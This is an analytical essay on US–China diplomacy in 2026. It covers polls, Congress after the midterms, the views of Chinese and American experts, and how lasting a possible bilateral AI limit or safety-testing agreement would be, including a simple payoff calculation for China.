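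Many Americans also believe their country is behind. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 31% of men and 41% of women said China was more advanced in AI, while 18% of men and 7% of women said the United States was. Those who chose China are probably wrong about frontier models, but their belief could still make it harder to win support for restraint. In the Arctic experiments, few respondents on the weaker side would reciprocate a small gesture.

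Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April survey preferred stricter AI rules even if these might cede the lead to China. The survey didn't ask about a real agreement, with named concessions and senators attacking it on television, so the support it found could shrink quickly.

### Quiet hawks and a Democratic Congress

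*Trump is poised to end Washington's Decade of the China Hawks* (Smith, 2025) reported that many hawks in Washington were not criticising Trump publicly, while key figures said in private that his dealmaking had lost the last, best chance to confront China. Some hawks praised him. Michael Pillsbury, a well-known China hawk at the Heritage Foundation, called the May 2026 summit "a stunning victory" and compared it to Nixon's visit, according to the Pacific Research Institute (2026), whose own commentary was much more sceptical.

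If the others are quiet out of fear, as Wright thinks, more of them should speak out as Trump gets weaker.

Some Republicans had already resisted Trump on chips. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman Brian Mast, approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales.

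The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Global Times' *Democrats win control of US Congress* (2026) reported early projections that they would hold at least 245 of the 435 seats in the House and 54 of the 100 in the Senate. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, so it could need as many as 13 Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a Trump veto of a chip bill could take up to 13 Republicans in the Senate and 45 in the House. Either party could therefore defeat a treaty on its own, and Congress could force new chip controls on Trump only with considerable Republican support.

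Trump can still hold talks, open a hotline and license chip sales without a vote in Congress. In commentaries translated by Sinification's *The “Blue Tsunami” and Strategic Stability*, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's foreign ministry, said the "steering wheel" of China policy stayed in the White House, though Congress would add friction. Diao Daming expected Trump to let some anti-China bills through in exchange for compromises on other matters. Zhu Zhengyu thought export control bills now had a better chance of bipartisan support, and that such laws would make it harder for the White House to offer chips in trade talks.

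The Democrats' victory also weakens one reason to expect cooperation begun by a hawk to last. In Schultz's model, such cooperation should survive because the hawk's dovish successor will want to continue it. But Liu Weidong, another of the scholars, points out that Democrats have long accused Trump of relaxing technology controls and making unprincipled deals for personal gain. Although Democratic voters are friendlier to China than Republican voters are, the party's leaders can criticise him for being too soft.

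### An opening, or concessions for nothing?

People can welcome Trump's approach without thinking that he is wise or that Xi is friendly. Jessica Chen Weiss, a former State Department official who found Biden's policy too hawkish, wrote in the *Financial Times* that Trump had created "real breathing room" between the United States and China. A commentator quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) called the shift auspicious, although he thought Trump had more or less stumbled into it.

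Their argument is about danger as well as trade. When two governments quarrel less, they are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and their officials have time to discuss AI before a crisis forces them to. Hass, though not an enthusiast, agrees that talk of a future war between the United States and China has receded, and that both governments have avoided disrupting the calm since October 2025.

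Wright thinks this calm will make a crisis more likely later. In his view, Xi wants a quiet period to build up China's strength, and Trump has given him one without asking for much in return. Wright's most serious example is Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state. It has placed itself inside the networks of American water, power and transport companies, and could use that access to launch destructive attacks in a war. Asked about Chinese hacking after the May summit, Trump said, "What they do, we do too." Wright objects that Trump is treating preparations for sabotage as ordinary spying and signaling to Beijing that they have no political consequences.

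Trump's answer could also have reassured Beijing a little, because he admitted that China has reason to fear American hackers. Gorbachev made a similar admission about Soviet forces in Europe, but he then cut them. Trump gave up nothing by making his remark, and neither side is known to have withdrawn its hackers.

China did give the United States something in return on trade. Hass reports that China tightened its controls on ingredients for fentanyl and released a detained pastor whose case Trump had raised. But it ordered 200 Boeing aircraft when Washington had expected 500, and American officials complained that it was only partly keeping its promise to supply rare earths.

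Wright's criticism is more convincing on AI, where the United States allowed the H200 sales and China accepted no limits in exchange. But China did not let any company buy the chips until shortly before September, and then allowed only small quantities, so the concession gave away little of the US lead.

The dispute is over which country will benefit more from a few quiet years. Both governments are using the time to become less dependent on each other. The United States is looking for other sources of rare earths, while China is trying to make its own high-end chips. If China succeeds first, Trump will have given up leverage that his successor needs. If China's chips stay as far behind as they were in late 2026, the United States will have lost little from the pause. It is too early to tell, and the answer may be different for chips than for Taiwan.

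### How each side reads the other

Chinese experts seem more confident about what Trump wants than about what the United States wants. They appear to see him as a conciliatory leader of a hawkish state. After the Shenzhen summit, Wu told Global Times that the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. But Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng of Tsinghua University, whom Hass quotes, still describe the United States as "the top strategic threat".

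Hass thinks Beijing may give more weight to sanctions, export controls and the 2025 AI plan than to Trump's compliments, because Trump cannot control everything his departments do. That would explain why friendly words have achieved so little. Hass adds that China has grown more confident since it made Trump retreat in the 2025 trade war, so it sees less need to make concessions to improve relations.

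Beijing sometimes holds back for reasons other than disbelief. Xi is dealing with a weak economy and a purge that has removed about half of the army's senior leadership. Officials who fear for their careers are unlikely to propose a bold AI agreement, even if they think the Americans are sincere.

The scholars' public remarks are imperfect evidence of what Xi believes. Several of them advise the government or work for institutions close to it, and they know Americans read what they say. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, was unusually frank in The Korea Times' *Trump's political humbling signals short-term gain, long-term pain for China* (2026). He said two more years of stability would be good for China because it could use them to prepare for "a final showdown on Taiwan or maybe another trade war".

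American sceptics have long said that China thinks this way. Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst, told ChinaTalk that Xi is unsentimental about personal ties, even with people he has known for decades, and that he uses summits to size up the other side. Czin thinks China mainly wants relief from American pressure while it strengthens itself for the next round.

Shen's remark fits this account, but it also fits the spiral model. A government that expects a tougher American president in 2029 would want time to prepare even if it had no plans to attack anyone. Sceptics in each capital expect the other side to use the calm to prepare for a confrontation, and both groups can find evidence for this view.

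Few Americans trust Xi. The share with at least some confidence in him to do the right thing in world affairs rose from 8% in 2023 to 17% in 2026, but 71% had little or none. In the American Compass survey, 70% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party controls both private companies and the army, and that anything that helps one can therefore help the other. Even a sincere promise from Beijing to keep its civilian AI laboratories separate from the army would therefore convince few Americans.

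### Friendship as a safeguard

Yao admits that the rivalry will continue but thinks Trump and Xi's relationship could stop a crisis. Trump distrusts his own officials and has a loyal following, while Xi can impose a concession on his party. If ships collided near Taiwan, the two men could settle the matter by telephone before their ministries had issued statements. An AI incident could leave even less time, and Xi might believe a quick explanation from Trump more readily than one from an official he had never met.

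Yao acknowledges that Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tsar Nicholas II exchanged affectionate messages in 1914 and still went to war, and that the cooperation between Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin hardly outlasted the Second World War. He counters with the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy and Khrushchev ended through private letters and a secret compromise.

Kennedy and Khrushchev were not friends, however. Both feared nuclear war, and each had something to trade. Their example shows the value of a direct channel more clearly than that of personal warmth. The hotline they set up remained in place after both men had left power, Khrushchev being the last to go in October 1964.

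China's behaviour suggests that it does not rely on Trump's friendship. According to Hass, Chinese officials want frequent meetings partly because they think Trump is less likely to turn against China while he is personally involved. Responsible Statecraft (2026) questions whether an arrangement that depends on the two leaders can last, because Trump is impulsive and Xi seems unwilling to share power.

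### What would bind the next president

Trump must leave office in January 2029, so any agreement that takes years to produce benefits will depend on his successors. The Straits Times' *Will Trump take a tougher stance on China after his election setback?* (2026) quotes Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, as saying that Beijing wants an American counterpart who can deliver on commitments. He expects Beijing to keep working with Trump but to ask for clearer timetables.

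The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gives Beijing a recent example of how a deal with Washington can go wrong. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, with inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the agreement as a treaty, because he had no prospect of winning the required two-thirds of the Senate. Before the talks ended, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

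Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, a month before he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected that important limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Inspections had given the United States a way to check Iran's compliance, but the agreement gave Iran no assurance that a new American president would stay in it.

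A hawkish president ended the Iran agreement that his dovish predecessor had made. An agreement that Trump made himself might last longer, since his Republican successors would find it harder to call it a surrender. But The Korea Times reports that analysts consider some potential successors, such as Secretary of State Marco Rubio, more hawkish on China than Trump. America's allies also worry about policy reversals. In the Lowy Institute's *America's revolving-door foreign policy leaves allies out in the cold*, Wright asks how countries can plan their economies if Washington imposes tariffs and removes them every four or eight years.

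A treaty would be much harder to make than an informal understanding, but only a little harder to leave. Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty without a Senate vote, though the treaty required six months' notice. Senators who have publicly voted for a treaty may also be embarrassed if the United States leaves it. An informal understanding, like the one on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, can lapse without an announcement.

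Notice can matter more than the legal form. Suppose that an AI limit is worth 1 a year to China while both sides keep it, and that Trump keeps it for his last two years. If his successor keeps it for a four-year term, China gains another 4. If the successor abandons it at once, China loses 6, because American laboratories can restart with more chips. With *s* as the probability that the successor keeps it, the agreement is worth

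2 + 4*s* − 6(1 − *s*) = 10*s* − 4

China should accept only if *s*, the chance that the United States stays in the agreement, is above 40%. If the agreement required a year's notice of withdrawal, and inspectors stayed during that year, China could restart at the same time as the United States, and its loss might fall from 6 to 3. The agreement would then be worth 7*s* − 1 more to China than no agreement, which is positive if *s* is above one-seventh, or about 14%. China could therefore accept even if it thought the next president would probably withdraw.

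A later president would also hesitate to leave an agreement if doing so immediately damaged the United States. Trump could reimpose sanctions on Iran at little risk to the American economy, but China can respond to a broken agreement by cutting off rare earths. This deterrent will weaken as the United States finds other suppliers. A law requiring American laboratories to test their models would last longer than a president's promise, because Congress would have to repeal it. A hostile administration could still enforce it badly.

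China's promises could also lapse when its leader changes. Hass reports that Xi is preparing for a fourth term as leader, with a party congress due in autumn 2027, so he will probably still be in power when Trump leaves. Washington therefore faces less risk of a change of leader in Beijing in the next few years, but it has no election date from which to predict when one will come.

The two governments could avoid most of these doubts by making short agreements. An agreement that ended in January 2029 would require Beijing to trust only Trump. The trade truce, which they renew for months at a time, already works this way, and an exchange of safety tests could too. A short-term limit on training frontier models would work less well, because companies plan data centres years ahead and would keep building them for when the limit expired.
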